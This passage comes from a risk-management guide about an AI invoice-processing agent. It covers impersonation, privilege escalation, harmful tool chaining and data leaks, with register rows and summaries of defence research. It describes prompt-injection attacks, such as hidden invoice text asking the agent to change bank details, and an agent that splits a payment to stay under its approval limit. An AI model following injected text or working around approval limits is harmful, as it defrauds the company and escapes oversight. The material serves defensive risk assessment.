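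The minutes of the July meeting record more support than opposition. One participant objected that the draft confused its definitions, and another doubted that every agent counts as a "workload", the group's term for a running program. Whether every agent counts as one affects which agents the guidance would cover.

The problem is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual proposal to the same group, that existing mechanisms suit a single organisation and a short chain of authority. If Harlow Print's agent passes a request to a delivery firm's agent, which then contacts the invoice agent, the company may have no reliable way to check who authorised the request.

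NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project is meant to produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more.

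A company buying an agent today has little reason to wait for either document, because both build on existing standards. It can ask the vendor whether each agent has its own identity, how long its credentials last, and whether its tokens name the user as well as the agent.

### When the agent is genuine

None of these controls would stop a fraudster who hides text in an invoice. The real agent reads the text, and the real harness signs the request to change the bank details. The certificate is valid, the agent is in the registry, and the grant chain leads back to the head of accounts payable.

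The same applies to messages between agents. If the warehouse agent accepts a false delivery note, it sends the invoice agent a correctly signed confirmation of goods that never arrived. Mutual TLS protects this message from alteration in transit but doesn't check whether it is true. The invoice agent should therefore treat a message from a known agent as a claim to check against other records, such as the warehouse's stock count.

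Authentication is still useful after such an incident because staff can see which agent made the payment and cancel its credential without stopping the others. The harm it could have done by then depends mainly on how much access it had.

### The register row

The row below covers a stolen credential. The head of IT security is a suitable owner for this row, unlike the earlier ones, because most of its controls concern credentials. If the company adds the warehouse agent, it will need another row for forged or repeated messages, with the code ASI07.

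The linked record should list who issues the agent's credential, where the private key is stored and how long each credential lasts. It should also include the date staff last cancelled a credential as a test and confirmed that the payment system refused it.

| Field | Impersonation of the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Description | A fraudster steals a credential that never expires and sends payment requests as the invoice agent, and the company pays for goods it did not order. |
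| Category | Payment fraud |
| OWASP code | ASI03 (2026 edition) |
| Likelihood, impact and exposure | Awaiting assessment |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response description | Replace the static key with short-lived credentials tied to a private key; give each agent its own identity; require mutual TLS for payment requests; limit the total the agent can pay in a day; compare the payment system's log with the harness's log daily; compare the registry with running agents monthly |
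| Residual risk | An attacker who controls the agent's server can still send requests as the agent, up to the daily limit. |
| Owner | Head of IT security |
| Status | Open |
| Agent identifier | FIN-AGENT-01 |

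## How does an agent come to use more access than its task or user allows?

The invoice agent can misuse its access even when no impostor is involved. In conventional computing, privilege escalation usually starts with a software flaw that lets an attacker turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. An agent often needs no such flaw, because it already has the access and no system checks whether the current user or task should have it.

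A company may give an agent too much access at the start, or add to it gradually. A system may keep acting on an access decision that was right when it was made but no longer is. Someone with limited access may also get the agent to use its broader access on their behalf.

### Access that is too broad from the start

Administrators often give an agent access to a whole system because choosing individual records takes longer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

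The invoice agent can edit any supplier's record. If the company has 3,000 suppliers and 350 of them send an invoice in a given quarter, the agent can change 2,650 records that it has no reason to open that quarter. These dormant records are useful to a fraudster because no real supplier is expecting a payment and would notice if it didn't arrive.

### Access that grows

Someone may let the agent issue refunds during a busy week and forget to remove the permission afterward. An unused permission causes no errors, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

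An agent's access can also grow without anyone making a decision about the agent. The agencies list unintended role inheritance among the causes. If the invoice agent belongs to a group called "finance systems", and an administrator gives that group access to payroll for two new accountants, the agent can read salaries too. Updates can also add access. OpenAI warns that a connector, which links an agent to another service, may be read-only today and gain a write action in an update. It recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

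Staff would find these changes by comparing the agent's actual permissions with the list in its linked record each month. They should get the actual permissions from each connected system, since the agent's own settings may not show permissions inherited from a group.

### Decisions that go out of date

Some systems check an agent's permissions once, when the agent starts, and reuse the result. Suppose the payment system confirms at nine o'clock that the agent may pay a supplier, Harlow Print. At eleven, finance suspends the supplier because of suspected fraud. If the payment system still relies on the nine o'clock check, it will accept a £6,000 payment from the agent to Harlow Print at two.

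The six agencies describe a similar fault in an agent that sorts customer support tickets. The organisation connects an outside scheduling component without a proper review and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent still relies on stored permissions, so it runs account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. Poor separation between agents also lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

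### The confused deputy and the procurement agent

The invoice agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses its own permission to edit supplier records for a clerk who lacks that permission. The clerk may not know that the edit is unauthorized, because the agent just makes it.

The agencies illustrate the confused deputy with their procurement scenario, although the attack also depends on the other weaknesses.

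| Step | What happens | What could have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. | Let the agent read contracts but not change them. |
| Review | The organisation evaluates the agent's permissions only at deployment. | Check permissions at each action. |
| Reliance | Other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent does. | Have them check approvals against the original records. |
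| Compromise | An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access. | Give the tool its own, much narrower credential. |
| Misuse | Through carefully worded requests, the attacker has contracts changed and payments approved. | Check the rights of whoever made the request. |
| Discovery | The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection. | Log where each request came from. |

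The scenario combines two ways an attacker could use the tool, and they need different remedies. If the tool runs with the agent's credential, the attacker can contact the payment system directly, and giving the tool a narrower credential would prevent this. If the tool can only return text to the agent, the attacker has to use that text to persuade the agent to make the payment. A narrower credential for the tool would not help then, because the agent would make the payment with its own credential.

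The scenario also shows why a "low-risk" rating can mislead. An assessor might rate a currency converter low-risk because converting currencies is harmless, but the rating should also reflect the access an attacker would gain by controlling the converter.

### The intersection rule

OpenAI wants each access request to establish who is acting, on whose behalf, and for what purpose and within what bounds. These questions lead to a rule: an agent's effective access should be only what the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task's scope have in common. In mathematical notation,

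E = U ∩ A ∩ T

where E is the effective access, U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the agent may take, T is the set the task needs, and ∩ (intersection) keeps only what the sets share.

Suppose a clerk who is allowed to view supplier records but not edit them asks the invoice agent for Harlow Print's payment terms. The agent is allowed to view and edit the records, although the task only requires viewing them.

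| | Read the record | Edit the record |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's rights (U) | Yes | No |
| Agent's rights (A) | Yes | Yes |
| Task's scope (T) | Yes | No |
| Result if the system checks all three | Allowed | Refused |
| Result if the system checks only the agent | Allowed | Allowed |

If an agent can edit every supplier record and the system checks only the agent's rights, a clerk without those rights can edit any record through the agent, even though nobody changed the clerk's account. An auditor who reviewed staff permissions would find nothing wrong.

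Checking only two of the three sets also leaves a gap. If the system doesn't check the user's rights, the clerk can ask for an edit, which then becomes part of the task. If it doesn't check the task, a manager who may edit records could ask a question about payment terms, and hidden text in the record could lead the agent to make a change. Both the manager's rights and the agent's would permit that change.

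The sets have to cover records as well as types of action. If the clerk may view only British suppliers, the agent should not show the clerk a French supplier's terms. Otherwise the clerk gains access even though the agent changed nothing.

Software outside the model has to apply the rule. The supplier database can do this if the agent's token identifies both the clerk and the agent and states the task's scope. When the agent runs on its own schedule, there may be no user whose rights can limit it, so the task's scope needs to be tighter.

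The rule can block useful work, because companies sometimes want an agent to do things for people who can't do them alone. A clerk who isn't allowed to edit bank details may still need to pass on a supplier's new address. The company can give the clerk a narrow right to submit a change for review, which keeps the exception visible and leaves the rule in place.

### Delegation from one agent to another

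Delegation can widen access when an agent passes a request to another agent that has rights it lacks. Suppose the clerk asks the warehouse agent to change Harlow Print's payment terms. The warehouse agent can't edit supplier records, so it passes the request to the invoice agent, which can. If the database checks only the invoice agent's rights, it will accept the change even though neither the clerk nor the warehouse agent is allowed to make it.

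The same rule works for a chain of agents if the system includes every agent in the calculation. With two agents, the effective access is U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ T. Adding an agent can then reduce access but can't increase it. This depends on every agent passing on the clerk's identity. If the warehouse agent makes the request in its own name, the database can't take the clerk's rights into account.

The agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating them without approval, an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. Suppose the invoice agent lets the warehouse agent read purchase orders for a stock count that ends at six on Friday. If the grant has no expiry time, an attacker who takes over the warehouse agent a month later can read what the company pays for everything it buys.

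An expiry time doesn't prevent misuse before a grant expires. Until then, a record of grants is more useful because staff can use it to find the grant and cancel it, along with any others that depend on it. The record alone doesn't stop an agent from granting too much access, so the system that issues credentials must compare each new grant with the one it came from and refuse any that allows more access.

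### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools played some part. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October attributed the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop, which gave an attacker access to a service container, a self-contained unit of running software. The company published a fuller incident report on 3 November.

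*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack back to a tampered programming tool that one of Binance's wallet engineers downloaded in June. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions.

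*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the first engineer had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool. "Vibe coding" means having an AI write software from a description. The attempted installation explains why the engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement in June, but it has little to do with the internal tool the attackers used in October.

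Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the internal tool was the only new element. The other steps were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and he says none of them required an AI model.

The public accounts do not establish what the AI tool's access contributed to the attack. The tool may have had rights that the compromised engineer lacked, which would make it a confused deputy. It may equally have used the engineer's own rights and saved the attackers some time. It is also unclear whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems without the tool. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems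 and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, which would make sense in either case.

An assessor can therefore cite Binance as evidence that attackers will use a company's internal AI tools once they are inside. But it would be wrong to put $6.3 billion in the impact field for privilege escalation by an agent, because the over-broad deployment permission that Segal mentions may have mattered more, and a company could have that problem without using any AI.

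### Least privilege and the trouble with prediction

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its work requires. The agencies recommend it for agents, and they recommend checking identity and authorisation at each request. For high-impact actions, they also recommend just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when the agent needs them.

Checking each action takes little computing power. If each of the company's 400 weekly invoices involves ten tool calls, the systems make 4,000 checks a week. But payments stop if the checking service fails, and staff may be tempted to set it to allow everything during a fault.

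Deciding what the checks should allow is harder. The company can use logs from the past three months to find which permissions the agent has used, and remove the rest. But this could remove a permission that the agent needs only at the end of the financial year, and keep one that it used unnecessarily.

Sometimes nobody can know in advance what access a task will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a certain email lists. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the need for Slack access becomes clear only once the agent reads the email. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The real need and the attack both reach the agent as text that a tool returns, so a rule that accepts every new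 need will also accept the attack.

### Permissions that change during a task

Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each tool call against a written policy. The policy lists the tools the agent may use and the details it may pass to them, such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary software makes the check and blocks any call that matches no rule.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent applies a change automatically only if the new policy allows no tool calls that the current one forbids. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks this for all possible calls. Any change that fails the check needs approval.

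The £8,400 invoice shows how this could work for the invoice agent.

| What the agent reads | Proposed policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The request to process the invoice | Pay any approved supplier up to £50,000 | Starting policy |
| The purchase order for £7,900 | Pay this supplier only, up to £7,900 | Narrower, so it applies at once |
| The supplier's message about a £500 delivery charge | Pay this supplier up to £8,400 | Wider, so it needs approval |
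| Hidden text on the invoice | Also edit the supplier's bank details | Wider, so it needs approval |

Progent prevents the last two changes from happening silently, but someone still has to tell the honest request from the fraudulent one.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt injection attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, workplace chat, travel and office tasks, and ASB has ten agent scenarios. The agents used GPT-4o, now an old model, unless the table names another.

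| Test | How Progent handled wider policies | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Approved all of them automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Never updated the first policy | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviewed the first policy and every widening | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | Approved all of them automatically | 6.8% | 0.5% |
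| ASB | Approved all of them automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read any hostile text. A company could therefore get much of this benefit from a fixed policy for each task. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions were very similar to those of legitimate tools.

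Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. At that rate, if each of the company's 400 weekly invoices led to two updates, staff would receive 48 approval requests a week, which is manageable. The share could be higher for invoices, because suppliers often add charges that the purchase order does not mention.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead an update to relax the rules. Progent's solver addresses the second problem only if the approver refuses bad requests. A reviewer who approves out of habit would protect no better than automatic approval did in the tests.

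Shi and colleagues also assume that the user is honest. This matters for the confused deputy, because a clerk who asks for a forbidden edit would get a task policy that allows it. The company can prevent this with fixed rules, which Progent applies before the task policy, but those rules would have to reflect each clerk's rights. A fixed rule that permits an action also takes precedence, so a carelessly written one would override a tighter limit in the task policy.

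Progent also does not stop an attack that needs only the access the task requires. A false invoice that matches a real purchase order could still lead to a payment, as could a series of steps that are each permitted.

### The register row

The row covers the clerk's request. The finance systems manager is a suitable owner because they decide who may edit supplier records and can change how the database checks requests. Even if the company has stopped the agent from changing bank and contact details, as the row for prompt manipulation proposes, the clerk could still use the agent to change payment terms.

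The linked record should list each of the agent's permissions, with the reason for it, who approved it and when it expires. Before scoring the row, the owner can search the logs for edits that the agent made at the request of staff who are not allowed to make those edits themselves.

| Field | Privilege escalation through the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Description | A clerk with no right to edit supplier records asks the invoice agent to do it. The editing tool does not check who is asking, and the company loses control over who can change bank details. |
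| Category | Unauthorised changes to financial records |
| OWASP code | ASI03 (2026 edition) |
| Likelihood, impact and exposure | Awaiting assessment |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response description | Have the supplier database check the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task's scope at each action; set an expiry time for every added permission and every delegation; block new connector actions until the owner reviews them; compare actual permissions with the linked record monthly |
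| Residual risk | A person who may edit records can still misuse the agent, and an approver may allow too wide a scope. |
| Owner | Finance systems manager |
| Status | Open |
| Agent identifier | FIN-AGENT-01 |

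## How can permitted steps combine into a harmful workflow?

A database that checks the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task's scope at every action can still allow a harmful workflow, because each check covers only one action. In unintended workflow chaining, the harm comes from the combination of steps and can occur without any step exceeding anyone's access.

### One invoice, three payments

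Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for £120,000, due on Friday. Payments above £50,000 need approval, and the approver is on holiday until Monday. The finance manager has told the invoice agent to pay suppliers on time, so the agent schedules three payments of £40,000.

| Payment | Approved supplier? | Within the £120,000 purchase order? | Below the approval limit? | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
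| Wednesday | Yes | Yes | Yes | £40,000 |
| Thursday | Yes | Yes | Yes | £80,000 |
| Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes | £120,000 |

Every check works correctly, but the rule limits the size of each payment, while the company wanted to limit how much it could spend on one purchase without a person's approval. The approver might have held back £12,000 until someone had inspected the shelves.

Companies often pay in instalments, and this may have been the only plan that met Friday's deadline, so the agent may not have been trying to avoid the approval.

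OpenAI suggests that assessors work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone else has to make a decision. Here, that is £50,000 multiplied by the number of payments the agent can make, though an assessor who looked only at the approval rule would put it at £50,000. Without a limit on the total, the company could lose all the money in its bank account.

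### Two approvals with different assumptions

Reading and writing can combine in the same way. Suppose Harlow Print emails to ask why its £6,000 invoice is late. The invoice agent opens the supplier's record, where a buyer has noted that the company will move to a cheaper printer in March. The agent replies that finance is reviewing the account before the change of supplier. Harlow Print now knows about a change the company wanted to keep quiet, and may withdraw its discount on the remaining orders.

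Whoever approved the agent's access to supplier records probably assumed that their contents would stay inside the company, and whoever approved the email tool probably assumed that the agent would tell suppliers only what they already knew. Each assumption was reasonable until the agent had both tools. Restricting email to addresses on file doesn't help, because Harlow Print's address is on file.

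OpenAI therefore advises companies to review each capability both alone and in combination. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, by Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), ranks the risks of enterprise agents by impact. Choosing the wrong tool is in the lowest tier, and tool chaining is the only tool risk in the highest. They assess the whole system because a harmless error in one part can cause harm through its interactions with other parts.

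### Tests of combined tools

Agents often pass on information that a recipient doesn't need, even when nobody is attacking them. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 2,150 multi-tool tasks, including 1,150 invented business workflows. For every private detail, the researchers specified which tools needed it. On the invented workflows, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the task. But they put private details into support tickets in about 51% of the cases where the details didn't belong there, and into handoff messages between teams in about 35%.

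An agent can also disclose information that no single tool provided. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete agreements. The report it sends to the employee's manager suggests that the employee is looking for another job.

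The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 harmless tasks of this kind. On average, 88.6% of the answers disclosed the sensitive conclusion. The share rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tools to 93.4% when it depended on five. Instructions to protect privacy helped only a little, and the lowest disclosure rate with them, averaged over four models, was 69.8%. The researchers designed every task to contain the pieces of a sensitive conclusion, so these rates don't measure how often such leaks happen at work.

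*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies deliberate misuse by the person instructing the agent. It presents 483 chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless on its own. In one, the agent compresses a document, deletes the original as a duplicate and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only copy. Honest employees could make the same three requests over a month.

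Eight models from 2024 and 2025 completed an average of 91.2% of the chains in simulated systems. GPT-4.1 completed 35.5% on real file and browser tools, where the attacker knew less about the system. Chaining explains only part of the problem, since a single request with the same final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time in a comparison on 390 of the cases, against 95.1% for the full chain. The most durable defence that Li and colleagues tested was adding safety guidance to the agent's instructions, and attacks still succeeded 78.1% of the time.

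### The number of possible sequences

An assessor who tried to approve every combination of n tools individually would have to review n(n − 1) ordered pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered triples, even if no tool repeats. Order matters because an agent can disclose a confidential record by email only if it reads the record before sending the email.

| Number of tools | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples | Triples if tools can repeat |
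|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 60 | 125 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 | 8,000 |

At ten minutes each, the 60 triples for the invoice agent would take ten hours to review. For an agent with 20 tools, the 6,840 triples would take 1,140 hours. Even the shorter list would omit the split invoice, because its three payments all use the same tool. The list also omits amounts and recipients, which often determine whether a workflow is harmful.

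Most sequences are harmless, so the assessor can start with what each tool does. The invoice agent's tools for supplier emails, purchase orders and supplier records give it access to confidential information. Two tools send text outside the company, including the payment tool, because a payment carries a reference that the supplier can read. Pairing each of the three tools that give access with each of the two that send text gives six pairs to examine for disclosure. For spending, the assessor needs to examine any tool that moves money and can run more than once.

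### Twenty steps that are each 99% reliable

Longer workflows also give ordinary mistakes more chances to occur. If a workflow has 20 independent steps and each works 99% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all 400 weekly invoices took 20 steps, about 73 would involve an error. Many of those errors would do no harm, such as a failed search that the agent repeats, so 18% is not the likelihood to enter in the register.

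Real errors are not independent, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. If the agent picks the wrong purchase order at step two, eighteen later steps can work as designed and the payment will still be wrong. The agent may compare the amounts correctly, write an accurate summary and schedule exactly the sum on that order.

The same model also tends to repeat its mistakes. If it confuses the day and the month on one supplier's invoices, it will probably do so on all of them. The company might have no errors for a month and then 50 in a day, which is harder to handle than one or two a day.

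If two independent checks each miss 1% of errors, together they miss only one error in 10,000. Two checks by the same model may miss the same errors, so the second adds much less. But a later step can catch an earlier mistake, for example when the payment system rejects an amount that exceeds the purchase order. The true success rate can therefore be above or below 82%, and the company has to measure it on complete workflows.

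### The agencies' scenario

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system in which one agent plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out actions. The problem starts with a small flaw in how the agents coordinate.

| Stage | What happens | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | The agents keep revising the plan and handing each other vague subtasks. | A limit on replans and handoffs |
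| Overload | Tool calls and messages multiply until they strain the system. | A limit on calls per minute |
| False outputs | Some parts fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results. | A rule that missing data stops the task |
| Acceptance | Other agents treat those results as true. | A check against the original records |
| Bad tool | An agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back and compromises another agent. | A list of approved tools |
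| Spread | The agents trust each other, so false information travels further and sensitive data becomes accessible. | Separate systems and credentials for each agent |

The agencies list this scenario under structural risks. An assessor still needs to distinguish the kinds of failure within it, because a limit on tool calls would stop the replanning but not correct a false result.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Invoice example | Early sign |
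|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful combination | Steps that work correctly produce a result nobody approved. | Three payments of £40,000 | An unexpected total or recipient |
| Runaway loop | Agents repeat or multiply work without making progress. | Endless searches for one purchase order | More tool calls per invoice |
| Spreading error | One false result becomes the basis for later steps. | A payment for goods that never arrived | The same wrong figure in several records |

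A loop can grow quickly if each failure creates more than one new task. Suppose the purchase-order system fails, and the agent replaces one failed search with two, by invoice number and by supplier name. If every search fails and the agent keeps replacing each one with two more, it will run 1,024 searches for a single invoice in the tenth round after the first failure, and 2,047 in total. At 2p a search, all 2,047 would cost about £41.

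The load that the agent's searches put on the purchase-order system may matter more than their cost. Thousands of searches could keep the system too busy to recover even after someone has repaired the original fault, so clerks who don't use the agent couldn't work either.

### Errors that spread between agents

Suppose the warehouse agent misreads a delivery note and reports that 400 boxes have arrived instead of 40. The invoice agent pays for 400, and a third agent tells the buyers they don't need to reorder. A clerk who checks finds that the delivery record, payment and stock report all agree, although all three depend on the same misreading.

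In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far such an error can spread. They planted one false claim in groups of agents and counted the agents that repeated or relied on it. They also estimated the chance that one agent would pass the claim to another in a single round of messages.

| How the agents connect | Estimated chance of passing on the claim | Agents with the claim at the end |
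|---|---|---|
| Through one central agent | 67% | 100% |
| In layers, each passing work to the next | 92% | 92% |
| In layers, with messages within each layer too | 85% | 82% |
| In an open network | 37% | 98% |

In the open network, each connection is fairly weak, but an agent may receive the same claim from several others. The researchers combine the chances for each connection with the same formula that applies to repeated injection attempts. If each connection has a 37% chance of spreading the claim, an agent that receives it from three senders has about a 75% chance of adopting it. The estimates also suggest that agents rarely recovered, dropping false claims they had adopted at a rate of at most 2.5% a round.

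The researchers planted the claim, so the results show how far an error may spread but not how often one starts. Xie and colleagues also tested a program that traces claims through the agents' messages and intervenes when it finds a false one. The program prevented the error from taking hold at the end in at least 89% of runs.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents on ten sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. They found that agents could weaken or correct an error as well as amplify it. By measuring how each agent responded to errors, they predicted fairly well which systems would be most affected, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between predictions and results (1 would be a perfect ranking).

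The researchers also used these measurements to choose where to give an agent extra evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and required 16% more text processing. The agents only answered questions, so a company can't expect the same gain for payments. But the result supports putting a check where errors do the most damage. For the misread delivery note, that would mean comparing it with the warehouse's stock count before the invoice agent pays.

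A company can test its own agents by planting a wrong quantity in the workflow and recording whether they correct, preserve, weaken or amplify it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which ran chains of two and three agents 500 times, uses these four categories to sort false claims.

These experiments also bear on the recommendation by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. If the approving agents have all read the same false message, their agreement is weak evidence. Each agent should check the original delivery note or purchase order, and it helps if the agents use different models.

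### Limits on totals

The simplest remedy for the split invoice is to base the approval rule on a total. The company has to decide which total to use.

| Amount that the limit applies to | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Full value of the invoice | The agent pays one £120,000 invoice in three parts. | A supplier bills £90,000 as two invoices of £45,000. |
| All payments on one purchase order | Both of these cases | A buyer divides the purchase between several orders. |
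| All payments to one supplier in 30 days | Purchases divided between several orders | It stops a regular supplier who bills £15,000 a week, because four invoices come to £60,000. |
| All the agent's payments in one day | A sudden run of payments to many suppliers | Small losses that continue for months |

A £50,000 limit on the running total would have blocked the payments on Thursday and Friday but allowed the first £40,000 on Wednesday, when the total was still below the limit. A rule based on the invoice's full value would require approval before any money leaves.

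The payment system should apply these limits, because it has a record of every payment. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. If the harness kept the total, a second agent or a restart could start it again from zero.

### Rules on data flow

A data-flow rule specifies where each piece of information may go. Hu and colleagues used a grid of details and tools to judge their agents after each task, and a company could use a similar grid to control an agent while it works.

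| Information | Payment system | Email to Harlow Print | Ticket for finance staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Print's invoice number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected payment date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harlow Print's full bank details | Yes | No | No |
| The buyer's note about changing supplier | No | No | No |
| Other suppliers' prices | No | No | No |

Software can easily find an account number in an email, but recognising the buyer's note after the agent has reworded it is much harder. A grid also can't list every conclusion the agent might draw by combining permitted details, as in the expense report.

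It is safer to keep the information away from the step that writes the email. The harness could give that step only the invoice number, the payment date and the supplier's question. The agent could still write a useful reply about an ordinary delay, but a clerk would have to answer anything more complicated.

### Fixed sequences and budgets

For sensitive work, the company can fix the order of steps in ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit control flows, which limit how far an agent can change its own plan. The payment system might refuse to pay an invoice until it has a matching purchase order, a delivery record and, where necessary, an approval for the full amount. The agent could still interpret a confusing invoice or draft a question to the supplier, but it couldn't skip a step or find another route to payment.

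A fixed sequence slows unusual cases, such as a deposit that the company owes before delivery. The company can add a second sequence for deposits or send them to a clerk. If it adds a sequence for every exception, it will end up with the kind of rule-based program that the agent was supposed to replace.

The agencies also suggest dividing the work between agents with separate roles, such as coordinating, reading and acting. This helps only if each agent has its own credentials and the acting agent checks what it receives.

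Budgets are the main control for loops. The company might allow 30 tool calls, three changes of plan and £1 of computing costs for each invoice. If 99% of logged invoices needed 18 calls or fewer, a limit of 30 should interrupt very few legitimate ones. The budget must cover any helpers the agent starts, or each helper would get another 30 calls.

An agent that reaches its limit may leave work half finished. For instance, it might have sent the supplier a query but left nothing in the company's records to explain it. The harness should save a list of completed steps and alert accounts payable, so that a clerk doesn't repeat those steps.

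### Tests of combinations

OpenAI wants companies to treat tests of combined capabilities as seriously as other security tests. For the invoice agent, testers could use a copy of the payment system and set up situations in which a harmful combination would be useful, such as an urgent £120,000 invoice with no approver available. They should judge the result by how much money the agent sent and who received which information, because each tool call may look correct on its own. They should repeat the tests whenever a tool changes, including when a vendor updates a connector.

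One successful test doesn't prove much, because an agent may choose different steps next time. If it splits the invoice in 1% of runs, 20 independent test runs have an 82% chance of missing the problem. Testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can check a limit in the payment system with a few attempts, because the system applies the same rule each time.

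The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, for deciding what to test. An analyst begins with a loss, such as a large payment without approval, and works back to the actions and conditions that could produce it. This avoids searching through thousands of tool sequences, but someone must first think of the loss.

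### The register row

The row covers an invoice that the agent splits. A supplier who splits an invoice is a different source and needs a separate row, although a limit on the purchase order's total helps with both. The email to Harlow Print belongs under data exposure.

The financial controller, who sets the company's approval limits, is a suitable owner. Before scoring the row, the controller can search the past three months for purchase orders with payments that were each below £50,000 but totalled more. The linked record should list the combinations that staff have tested, the number of runs and the agent's current budgets.

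| Field | Split payments by the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Description | The invoice agent has instructions to pay on time, and the approval limit applies to each payment separately. It pays a £120,000 invoice in three payments of £40,000, and the company spends the whole sum without anyone's approval. |
| Category | Unapproved spending |
| OWASP code | ASI02 (2026 edition) |
| Likelihood, impact and exposure | Awaiting assessment |
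| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response description | Have the payment system require approval based on the invoice's full value and the purchase order's total; limit the agent's total payments in a day; fix the sequence of checks before payment; set a budget of steps and costs for each invoice; test combinations of tools after every change |
| Residual risk | Someone may divide a purchase between several orders, and the agent may find a harmful combination that nobody has tested. |
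| Owner | Financial controller |
| Status | Open |
| Agent identifier | FIN-AGENT-01 |

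## How do agent threats connect with data exposure and vendor risks?

When the invoice agent tells Harlow Print that the company is changing printers, it leaks confidential information. Many registers already have a row for data exposure, and many have one for harm that comes through a vendor. The five agent threats usually occur between the vendor problem and the data exposure. The trouble starts at a vendor, an agent does something it shouldn't (or somebody acts in its name), and data reaches the wrong people.

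Incidents don't always follow this order. A fraudster's email can start one with no vendor involved, and an agent can lose money without exposing any data. Exposed data can also lead to another incident, because stolen records sometimes contain credentials that attackers can use to break in again.

### One incident in three rows

The customer-support scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contains all three kinds of risk. An attacker takes over an outside scheduling component and exploits the agent's out-of-date permissions, which leads to data theft and financial manipulation. The scenario gives no figures, so the amounts in the table are invented.

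| Row | What happens | Owner | Loss counted in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor risk | An attacker takes over the scheduling component. | Head of procurement | £10,000 to replace the component |
| Privilege escalation | The agent acts on out-of-date permissions, and the attacker obtains false refunds. | Head of customer support | £30,000 in refunds |
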